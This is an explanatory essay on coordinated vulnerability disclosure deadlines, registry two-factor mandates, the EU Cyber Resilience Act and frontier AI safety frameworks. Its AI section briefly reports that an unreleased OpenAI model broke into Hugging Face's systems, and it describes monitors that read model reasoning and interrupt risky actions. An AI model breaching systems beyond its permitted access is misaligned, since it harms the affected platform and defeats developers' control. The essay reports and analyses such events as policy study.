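- If the maintainer replies, the finder can wait, and the maintainer sends an update at least every five working days.
- The two sides try to publish the flaw and the fix together, and the maintainer credits the finder.

The five days are for starting a conversation, and the finder decides how long to allow for a fix. CERT instead gave makers a fixed period, which by 2001 was 45 days. In 2014 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 29147, a standard on how makers should receive reports and announce fixes, but it set no common deadline.

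Researchers have converged more on the form of their disclosure policies than on the deadlines they set. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* provides ready-made clauses with a blank for the number of days. The security company Rapid7 (2022) notifies CERT/CC after 15 days and publishes after 60, while Google's researchers chose a 90-day deadline.

### Project Zero's 90-day rule

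Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting makers choose when flaws would be published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team gave every maker 90 days, after which it would publish the flaw with or without a patch.

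Google's Project Zero soon published unfixed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that, after the resulting controversy, the team added a 14-day grace period to its 90-day deadline for makers with a patch already scheduled. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when a patch came early. The aims, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, were more thorough patches and more time for users to install them. From 2021, if a maker patched a flaw by the deadline, the team published the flaw 30 days after the patch.

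In July 2025, Project Zero made another change to address delays between software makers. Willis (2025) describes cases in which an open-source project had fixed a flaw but the companies that built products on its code had not yet passed the fix on. Within a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero began announcing which product it had found the flaw in, but not what the flaw was.

Makers have mostly met the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws that the team reported from February 2015 to July 2025 and counts in its statistics, makers fixed 85 percent within 90 days and 12 percent during the two-week grace period. The remaining 3 percent became public without a patch. The team's lifetime totals imply that before the grace period existed, 17 percent of flaws became public without a patch. Makers still miss the 90-day deadline about as often, but they now fix four in five of the late flaws during the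 grace period.

Project Zero also mentions one software maker that responded 40 percent faster over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own examples, and other things changed over those years. The team acknowledges that some makers prioritized the flaws it reported at the expense of those reported without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from changing the order in which flaws were fixed.

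### Did the threat make makers faster?

The best-known statistical study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly software makers patched public and private flaws. Makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a flaw at any given moment once it was public. If a maker had a 1 percent chance per day of patching a private flaw, half of such flaws would have a patch after 69 days. At 2.5 percent per day, half would have one after about 27. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of Linux that reviews earlier research, puts the time saved in Arora and colleagues' study at 35 days.

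Comparing the two groups of flaws directly gives the opposite impression. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016) plotted the study's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that public flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. This is probably because researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers patched those first.

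The blog then adjusted for severity and other factors and concluded that privately reported flaws took 35 percent longer to patch, or 63 percent in a later version. However, it appears to misread its model, which estimates the rate of patching, so a positive coefficient for private reports means faster patching. On that reading, makers patched privately reported flaws of average severity faster in 2001 and 2002 and more slowly only in 2003. The model fits the data poorly, as the blog notes, so it doesn't overturn Arora and colleagues' result, but it suggests that the result is sensitive to how one adjusts for severity and year.

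Publishing working attack code seems to have a different effect from only describing the flaw. The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited flaws. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, attackers got a head start when attack code came out before the patch, and companies did not treat the problem as more urgent. But the study covered only exploited flaws, so it leaves out every case in which the threat of publication led developers to release a patch before anyone attacked.

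Software makers now patch most flaws before the public learns of them. *The Sound of Silence* cites a large analysis in which 80 percent of flaws since 2008 were patched before they were made public. Smaller projects may do worse. A study of 1,396 reports about Python packages, cited in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), found that 41 percent of the flaws were fixed only after publication, with a median delay of two months.

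### Two safeguards with different floors

Coordinated disclosure combines two safeguards, and an impatient researcher affects them in opposite ways. One is the embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date. The embargo is close to a pure weakest-link safeguard, because it ends as soon as anyone who knows about the flaw publishes it. Each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely, which is partly why Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with other affected companies.

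The other safeguard is prompt patching, which depends on the maker. A researcher who is willing to publish has an effect like that of the fine in the worked example from Polborn's model. The maker may still believe that the flaw is harmless, but ignoring it can now lead to publication. A maker also can't know which researcher will find the next flaw, so it has a reason to prepare for the least patient one. On this account, the people whom Culp accused of anarchy weakened secrecy and raised the standard for patching.

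A fine normally falls on the offender, but publishing a flaw when the software's maker misses the deadline exposes users to attack. Project Zero replies that the added danger is slight, because its reports usually describe only one step of an attack, and anyone able to supply the other steps could manage without the report. That argument was reasonable when few people had the skill to build an attack.

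The threat of publication also works best on a company that has customers to lose and engineers it can move to the problem, and many open-source maintainers have neither.

### Maintainers who reject embargoes

Developers of Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers and Android phones, have never fully accepted the norm. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in 2008 that he considers security bugs normal bugs and sees no reason to single them out. Kernel developers often can't tell which bugs an attacker could use, but fixing every bug promptly protects users whether or not an attacker could use it. The kernel's security team accepts private reports, but once a fix is ready, the team will normally delay its release by no more than a week. Most security bugs in Linux have become public before developers fixed them.

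Nick Wellnhofer, a volunteer, maintained libxml2, a component for reading structured documents that Apple, Google and Microsoft have all used. In 2025 he announced that he would no longer accept embargoes. He would publish security reports immediately, like any other bug report, and the flaws would be fixed when somebody had time. Handling the reports took him several hours a week, and the companies that relied on his work were not paying for it.

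Wellnhofer was complaining about the burden of the work, not dismissing the danger. That burden, *c* in the first section's inequality, had become too great for one unpaid person. A deadline could not have made him patch faster, but money or another programmer might have.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI has increased that burden for many volunteers, in some cases with worthless reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026, he ended the project's cash rewards for reported flaws after a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist.

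Accurate reports create work too. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Without that filtering, the projects would have had to sort through the raw findings themselves.

AI also makes it more likely that several people find the same flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in 2026 to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. The security firm Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers owed researchers a quick response because researchers offered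 rare insight and confidentiality. He thinks both are much less valuable now that attackers and maintainers can run the same models.

If there is a 2 percent chance each month that someone else finds a flaw, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 6 percent. If the monthly chance is 30 percent, the chance over 90 days rises to 66 percent, and a 30-day embargo would reduce it to 30 percent. Schneier's side of the 2001 argument therefore becomes stronger as models improve and make rediscovery more likely.

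A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source projects leave more of these clues because they usually make their fixes in public.

### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero replaced its rule for publishing security flaws on November 13, 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. That period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The new rule also removes the grace period and the extra month users had to install a patch. The table shows how long before or after the patch a flaw would be published for three software makers that patch at different speeds.

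| Rule | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 | Patch on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to November 2026 | 30 days after | 30 days after | 20 days after, if granted a grace period |
| From November 13, 2026 | 43 days after | 7 days after | 10 days before |
| From February 2, 2027 | 13 days after | 23 days before | 40 days before |
| From January 3, 2028 | 17 days before | 53 days before | 70 days before |

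By 2028 all three makers would have to work much faster to protect their users. Silvanovich thinks the extra month had become pointless, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It still makes a few exceptions, such as for flaws that attackers are already using.

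Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, the company's deadline will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. One reason it gives is that others increasingly find the same flaws independently. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Anthropic also disclosed that it had left some serious flaws unpublished past its existing 90-day deadline and gave their maintainers another 30 days, although a deadline puts less pressure on maintainers when the finder doesn't enforce it.

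Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the disclosure deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that engineers might fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a worse one that didn't, or stop trying to meet deadlines they considered impossible. In response, Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline gradually.

These objections are strongest for volunteer maintainers. Suppose a maintainer needs 60 days to fix a flaw whatever the deadline. Under a 90-day rule, the flaw stays private until it is fixed, while under a 30-day rule it is public for a month before the fix. The shorter rule helps only if it speeds up the fix or if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. AI makes it more likely that attackers would find the flaw, but it also makes turning a report into an attack much easier, which undermines Project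 Zero's old argument that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm.

AI can also help fix flaws faster. Anthropic says it will include a patch or a temporary remedy with its reports where possible, and agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings. In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, so they could repair software before attackers had similar tools.

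Others want the people who write the fixes to keep more control. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws, which is based on the PHP effort and lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed should not displace a process built on human trust.

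These are all private rules, unlike the duty to report exploited flaws under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. In January 2027, a maintainer could receive a report of one serious flaw from Anthropic, with 30 days to fix it, and a report of another from Project Zero, with 90 days. If both groups had found the same flaw, the maintainer would have 30 days.

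## Open-source software: security rules for those who publish packages

A disclosure deadline deals with mistakes in a program, but an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish harmful code in the maintainer's name without exploiting such a mistake. Many open-source developers distribute their work through package registries, where other developers download shared components. Two of the largest are GitHub's npm, for the JavaScript language, and the nonprofit Python Software Foundation's PyPI, for Python. For years both registries let maintainers decide how well to protect their accounts, but since 2022 they have required some protections.

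### How one account can expose thousands of programs

A dependency is a package that another program needs to run, and dependencies usually have dependencies of their own. Suppose a volunteer maintains a small package that formats dates. Twenty other packages use it, and 50 different programs use each of those. The date package is then part of 1,000 programs, and most of their developers have never heard of it. If an attacker publishes a harmful version, many of those programs may download it with their next update.

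*Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of npm, found that harmful code in a single package could affect thousands of others, and that the compromise of one maintainer's account could cause enormous damage. In 2023, Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator quoted in SC Magazine, warned that an attacker who gets into a developer's computer through one harmful package can go on to attack the projects that developer maintains.

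The safeguard at issue is two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app or a hardware key. Suppose a program depends on packages from 40 maintainers, an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance per year of taking over any account that has only a password, and two-factor login cuts that chance by 99 percent.

| Maintainers using two-factor login | Chance per year that an attacker takes over at least one account |
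|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 20 of 40 | 10% |
| 39 of 40 | 0.7% |
| All 40 | 0.2% |

Each additional careful maintainer reduces the risk, so it does not depend only on the least careful one. But once 39 of the 40 are careful, the last one accounts for over two-thirds of the remaining risk. Attackers also look for the easiest account to break into, so the risk depends more on the least careful maintainer than these independent chances suggest.

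### What maintainers think of security work

In 2020 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, and a laboratory at Harvard surveyed open-source contributors. According to AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020), 1,196 people answered at least one question about their contributions and just over 600 finished the survey. Respondents spent an average of 2.27 percent of their time on security, or about 14 minutes a week for someone who contributes ten hours, and had little desire to spend more.

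The figure is narrower than many headlines implied. *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (2021) quotes the survey report, which refers to time spent "responding to security issues", so a developer who writes careful code from the start may have reported almost no security work. Still, some respondents plainly disliked security work. Flare's *Open source developers not interested in solving code security issues* quotes descriptions of it, including "a soul-withering chore".

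People can find a chore boring and still believe that neglecting it is dangerous, so these answers are little evidence of what developers believe about risk. Maintainers also bear only a small part of the harm. If an attacker used the date package to steal passwords, most of the victims would be strangers to the volunteer. Lack of pay can't be the whole explanation either, since BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time* reports that 51.65 percent of respondents had paid work developing open-source software, though their employers may have been paying for new features rather than security work.

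Attitudes may have changed since. In mid-2024, Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to follow security practices, surveyed more than 400 maintainers, about 60 percent of whom were unpaid. Grams reports in *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security* that the share of their time they spent on security was about three times what it had been for maintainers a few years earlier. Tidelift's contacts are probably more interested in security than most maintainers. The increase also doesn't show how much of the work they chose to do and how much users demanded.

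### After Heartbleed: money, badges and scores

The first large effort to improve open-source security relied on persuasion. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the component that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Attackers could use it to read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. A handful of developers maintained OpenSSL, which received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which large technology companies paid for work on neglected components, including OpenSSL.

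In 2016 the initiative added a badge that projects could display. To earn it, maintainers answer an online questionnaire about their own project, including whether they publish instructions for reporting flaws and how quickly they fix serious ones. The badge is free, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. By the early 2020s several thousand projects had started the questionnaire and several hundred had passed, including the Linux kernel and curl. At that time npm alone held about two million packages. Many of those were tiny or abandoned, so a low share of badges was unsurprising, but other software can still depend on an abandoned package.

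The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, took over this work. Its Scorecard, which appeared in late 2020, is a program that inspects a project's public files and rates it from 0 to 10 on a series of checks, such as whether a second person reviews changes to the code. Maintainers don't have to fill in forms or give permission, so OpenSSF can scan about a million projects a week. But that figure measures only how many projects are scanned, and a maintainer may never see the score or act on it.

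The money that followed Heartbleed improved OpenSSL by letting developers work on it full-time. The badge is less likely to have reached the most careless maintainers, because those who volunteer for a standard tend to be close to meeting it already, as with the companies that registered biosafety committees in the 1980s.

### The registries require two-factor login

Two-factor login was also voluntary at first. npm introduced it in 2017, and PyPI followed in 2019 with a grant from the Open Technology Fund (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*). Few people used it. According to GitHub, about 6 percent of npm users had turned it on in May 2022, when GitHub's first requirements had only just begun.

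GitHub (2021) had announced those requirements after a series of incidents on npm. It applied them first to the packages with the most dependents (other packages that rely on them). *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) also defined a wider group of "high-impact" packages as those with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents.

| Date | Registry | Who had to use two-factor login |
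|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents |
| May 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the top 500 |
| Late 2022 | npm | Maintainers of all high-impact packages |
| August 2023 | PyPI | New users |
| January 2024 | PyPI | All users |

Other npm publishers had to enter a code that the registry emailed to them, a weaker check that GitHub introduced in *Enrolling all npm publishers in enhanced login verification* (2021). PyPI requires a second factor to upload anything or manage a project, but not to browse or download packages. Nearly all active publishers there therefore use one, though a dormant account may have only a password until its owner returns. The best count of compliance comes from GitHub's main site, which in 2023 began requiring two-factor login from people who contribute code. About 95 percent of those asked had turned it on by the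 following spring.

It is harder to say how many takeovers the rules have prevented. Weeks before PyPI's deadline, an attacker got into a user's account, removed the user from their own projects and deleted the account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2023) advises readers to turn on two-factor login at once. OpenSSF cites Microsoft's finding that a second factor stops 99.9 percent of attempts to take over accounts on its services. That figure probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker, who can use a fake login page to trick a maintainer into entering the code as well as the password. When someone tried this on PyPI users in August 2022, accounts with hardware keys were safe, according to TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing*.

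### The atomicwrites protest

PyPI had first planned to cover only "critical" projects, meaning the top 1 percent by downloads over six months. Its announcement in July 2022 annoyed some of those projects' maintainers. In *A defunct project of mine has been categorized as "critical"*, a maintainer who posts as skip described being congratulated on the status of a package he had abandoned, which had a notice in its description to use something else. He asked how to remove the label.

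PyPI did not let maintainers opt out of having a package designated critical. Markus Unterwaditzer, who maintained a popular package called atomicwrites, got around this by deleting the package and uploading it again. The new copy had no download history, so it wasn't critical. But as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2022) explains, the deletion broke the installation of every project that required a particular older version, until PyPI's administrators restored the old versions.

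Unterwaditzer said he would rather write code for fun and worry about the security of other people's software when somebody paid him to. He had not claimed that account theft was unlikely. Other maintainers shared his complaint but accepted two-factor login. In *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI*, a forum discussion that followed, the owner of several critical packages thought everybody should use two-factor login, but worried that a ban on deleting packages would look like taking power from maintainers to help corporations that pay them nothing.

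The episode also exposed a weakness in rules that cover only important packages. Maintainers whose packages become popular get extra duties, which gives them a reason to avoid having their packages labeled important. Once PyPI extended the requirement to everyone in 2024, maintainers could no longer avoid it by uploading a package again.

### Why the mandates held

A registry controls the one step that every publisher has to take. Python's standard installation tool looks for packages on PyPI by default, so a maintainer who leaves in protest loses most potential users. Maintainers who refuse two-factor login can no longer publish, which most would mind far more than spending a few minutes on setup. Those who consider account theft a serious danger and those who think the fear is overblown have therefore converged on the same practice, without the registries persuading anybody about the size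 of the risk.

Low cost also mattered. Phone apps that generate codes are free, and Google paid for 4,000 hardware keys for maintainers of critical PyPI projects. GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022) describes how npm added support for security keys and fingerprint readers between its first two deadlines. These improvements probably contributed to the rise in use, but few people had used npm's basic two-factor authentication in the more than four years it had been available, so convenience alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

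The rules also created work for the registries. When people lose their phones, somebody has to check who they are before letting them back in. Talk Python notes that PyPI relies on a handful of volunteers and a small staff, and that these requests add up for them. This is one reason both registries started with a limited group.

A computer can also check compliance with this rule by confirming that someone entered a valid code, but it can't confirm that they read a stranger's contribution carefully before accepting it.

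### What two-factor login could not stop

In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating slow logins discovered a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) in xz Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent over two years making useful contributions to the project. Its sole maintainer was an overworked volunteer, and other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, had complained that he worked too slowly. He eventually gave Jia Tan the right to publish releases. By the time the engineer found the backdoor, the harmful versions had reached only some test editions of Linux.

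No login rule would have stopped the xz attack, because the attacker was a legitimate maintainer and could have used two-factor login. Linux distributors had also taken xz from the project's own releases, not from npm or PyPI, but registries could face the same kind of attack. Part of the harmful code was in the release files but not in the public source code, where others might have noticed it. PyPI and npm have since expanded tools that let users check which source code a package came from and which system built it. This information would make a mismatch between a package and its source code easier to spot if someone looks, but it can't show whether a maintainer is honest.

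In September 2025, a worm that infected hundreds of npm packages exposed a different gap. Roughly as Stufft had warned, it stole credentials from developers' computers and used them to infect other packages those developers maintained. The stolen credentials included access tokens that let automated systems publish without a person logging in, so even maintainers with well-protected logins were vulnerable.

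GitHub responded by abolishing npm's older, long-lived tokens and shortening the life of new ones. It also began moving maintainers from login codes, which a fake page can capture, to security keys. In May 2026 it added staged publishing. As The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, so a stolen token alone is not enough to publish it. While staged publishing remains optional, the maintainers least worried about attacks are the least likely to use it, as they were with two-factor login before 2022.

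### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts most of the responsibility on companies that sell products containing software. A company that uses the volunteer's date package in a smart lock must check the package with due care, for instance by looking at its history of security updates. If the company finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and, where applicable, share the fix. It can't excuse itself by saying the volunteer thought the flaw was harmless. Serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

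Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, recalls open-source developers' alarm at the original proposal in 2022, which left unclear when publishing free software counted as a commercial activity. The final law is much milder than they had feared. It excludes software that its makers don't monetize, even if they accept donations without seeking a profit. People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the law. Hosting packages does not in itself make a registry a distributor, so the law leaves rules like PyPI's to the registries.

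The law creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers, called "open-source software stewards". These are organizations, such as certain foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks, but authorities can't fine them for any violation. The law is less clear on whether a company can sell one edition of its software and act as steward of a free edition. Fermigier points out that the English and French texts differ on this. The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 allows it, but isn't binding.

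The reporting duty has applied to manufacturers since September 11, 2026, and covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

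Stewards have more time, though official material is confusing about this. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists stewards among those who report and gives no separate starting date for them. Under the law, manufacturers' reporting starts early, but the article on stewards applies from December 11, 2027. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) also uses the later date. Most of the law's other duties begin then, including the ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws. Products already on the market by that date are exempt from these other duties unless the manufacturer substantially changes them.

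Preparations for the Cyber Resilience Act are behind. Fermigier found that, as of September 2026, the EU had not published any of the technical standards that would give companies a simple way to show compliance. Three months earlier, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported an OpenSSF warning that 66 percent of open-source practitioners were unready for the law or unaware of it. Being unprepared matters less for volunteers with no legal duties, but they could still get unexpected, urgent questions from manufacturers who have 24 hours to send a report.

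If authorities enforce the law, it should raise the minimum level of security for products sold in the EU, but not for packages. The volunteer can keep ignoring security reports, and the lock company must then repair the date package itself or find another. A university or charity that uses the package directly gets no such protection unless the company's fix reaches the maintainer.

### Who does the extra work?

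The strongest complaint against mandates is that they add work for people who never agreed to provide a service. Most open-source licenses offer the software "as is", without any guarantee. OpenSSF supported PyPI's rule in 2022 but called the burden on maintainers a legitimate concern, since users rarely pay them and each new requirement can feel like a guarantee they aren't paid to give. A registry can enforce the rule because maintainers have nowhere else to go, so their compliance is little evidence that they consent.

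Defenders of the two-factor login rule have a good answer. The cost is small, and free keys and apps reduce it further. A stolen account also makes work for other volunteers, including the people who run the registry and have to clean up. These points are less persuasive for demands that take hours, such as reviewing every contribution or answering a company's security questionnaire, because free tools don't give volunteers more time.

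Exemptions like the EU law's deal with this by sparing volunteers the duty altogether, but then somebody else has to do the work or it doesn't get done. Another option is to pay maintainers to do it. The EU law lets the Commission set up voluntary security assessments for open-source projects, which manufacturers or governments could pay for. No such scheme existed by September 2026, and Fermigier lists who pays maintainers as an open question. Most of the money behind the registry mandates went into login systems and hardware, not maintainers' time.

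The xz attack shows that volunteer maintainers' time matters for security as well as fairness. The maintainer of xz was short of time and gave access to a stranger who offered to help. If new rules wear out more volunteers, some will look for a successor in a hurry, and two-factor login won't help them judge whether that person is trustworthy.

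## AI safety frameworks: who adopted them and how far they differ

Frontier AI developers have no gatekeeper like the package registries, which could impose two-factor login because almost every publisher depends on them. Many developers have instead written their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing their models for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards that follow. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies have now published a framework. The documents look alike, but two companies could each follow their own framework and still treat the same dangerous model differently.

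### From threat to decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the frameworks down into their parts. A typical one works like this:

- **Threat.** The developer describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon.
- **Capability threshold.** It sets a level of ability at which that threat calls for stronger safeguards.
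- **Test.** It checks whether a model has reached the threshold. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer.
- **Safeguard.** Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the parameters that a thief could copy and run. Others, such as filters on questions and answers, make a released model harder to misuse.
- **Decision.** Executives or a committee decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training or release the model.

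This design makes it easier for people who disagree about risk to accept a framework, much as the Asilomar principles did for biologists. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a terrorist can still promise to add safeguards if it does, because they don't expect to have to add them.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each kind. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open up new ones. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

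In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal.

OpenAI's models approached this threshold quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag hacking exercises rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development.

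OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. It also set up automated monitors to read the model's written reasoning, including during training, and interrupt risky actions. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first model to do so.

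*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework thus led OpenAI to use more computing and delay training before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous.

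These changes were also a response to an incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so a model could cause a real breach without triggering the framework's strictest safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework.

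OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the leaders, and the board can reverse their decision.

### What AI Safety Levels took from biology

In the first framework, Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) loosely on the biosafety levels. Each level adds to the precautions of the one below.

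| Level | Models it covered in 2023 | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Those that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Anthropic's own Claude 2 | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of copying themselves without help | Security against most attackers, and intensive expert testing of each product before release |
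| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | To be set before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model |

The last row shows the analogy's main weakness. BSL-4 laboratories handle pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built. Anthropic compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". Biologists also have a common manual, written by government agencies that don't compete with their laboratories. AI Safety Levels were Anthropic's own scale, and its rivals were free to use another scale or none.

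Anthropic has since stopped setting fixed levels for future models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses levels to describe current safeguards, but calls a list of specific controls for future capabilities "overly rigid". Under the policy, a developer should instead make a strong argument that its model is safe enough. The WHO made a similar change when it replaced numbered levels with each laboratory's own risk assessment.

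A list of controls can constrain a developer who thinks they are unnecessary, but a duty to make a strong argument constrains that developer much less unless somebody else judges the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and it would eventually like third parties to judge the arguments.

### Who adopted a framework, and when

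Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American startup, published their safety frameworks in 2024. Seven others did so in early 2025, around the deadline: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Their public promise to publish by that date explains the timing better than growing worry about AI, since seven companies are unlikely to have become more worried within a few weeks of one another.

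Adoption then stopped. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that made the Seoul promise and have not kept it:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), from China
- Mistral AI, from France
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates

METR does not count the other two signatories, IBM and Samsung. IBM only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices.

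DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. None of the twelve companies that METR lists as having published one is Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba must follow Chinese AI regulations, so the lack of a framework doesn't mean they take no precautions. But outsiders have no public statement of what the companies would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

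### The same parts with different contents

METR's December 2025 count shows how far the twelve frameworks have converged in form.

| Part of the framework | Companies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight arrangements | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for tests | 9 |
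| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company's framework describes oversight and updates, but a third of them give no conditions for stopping development. The frameworks also cover different threats. Google DeepMind's covers five kinds, including manipulation and misaligned AI, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

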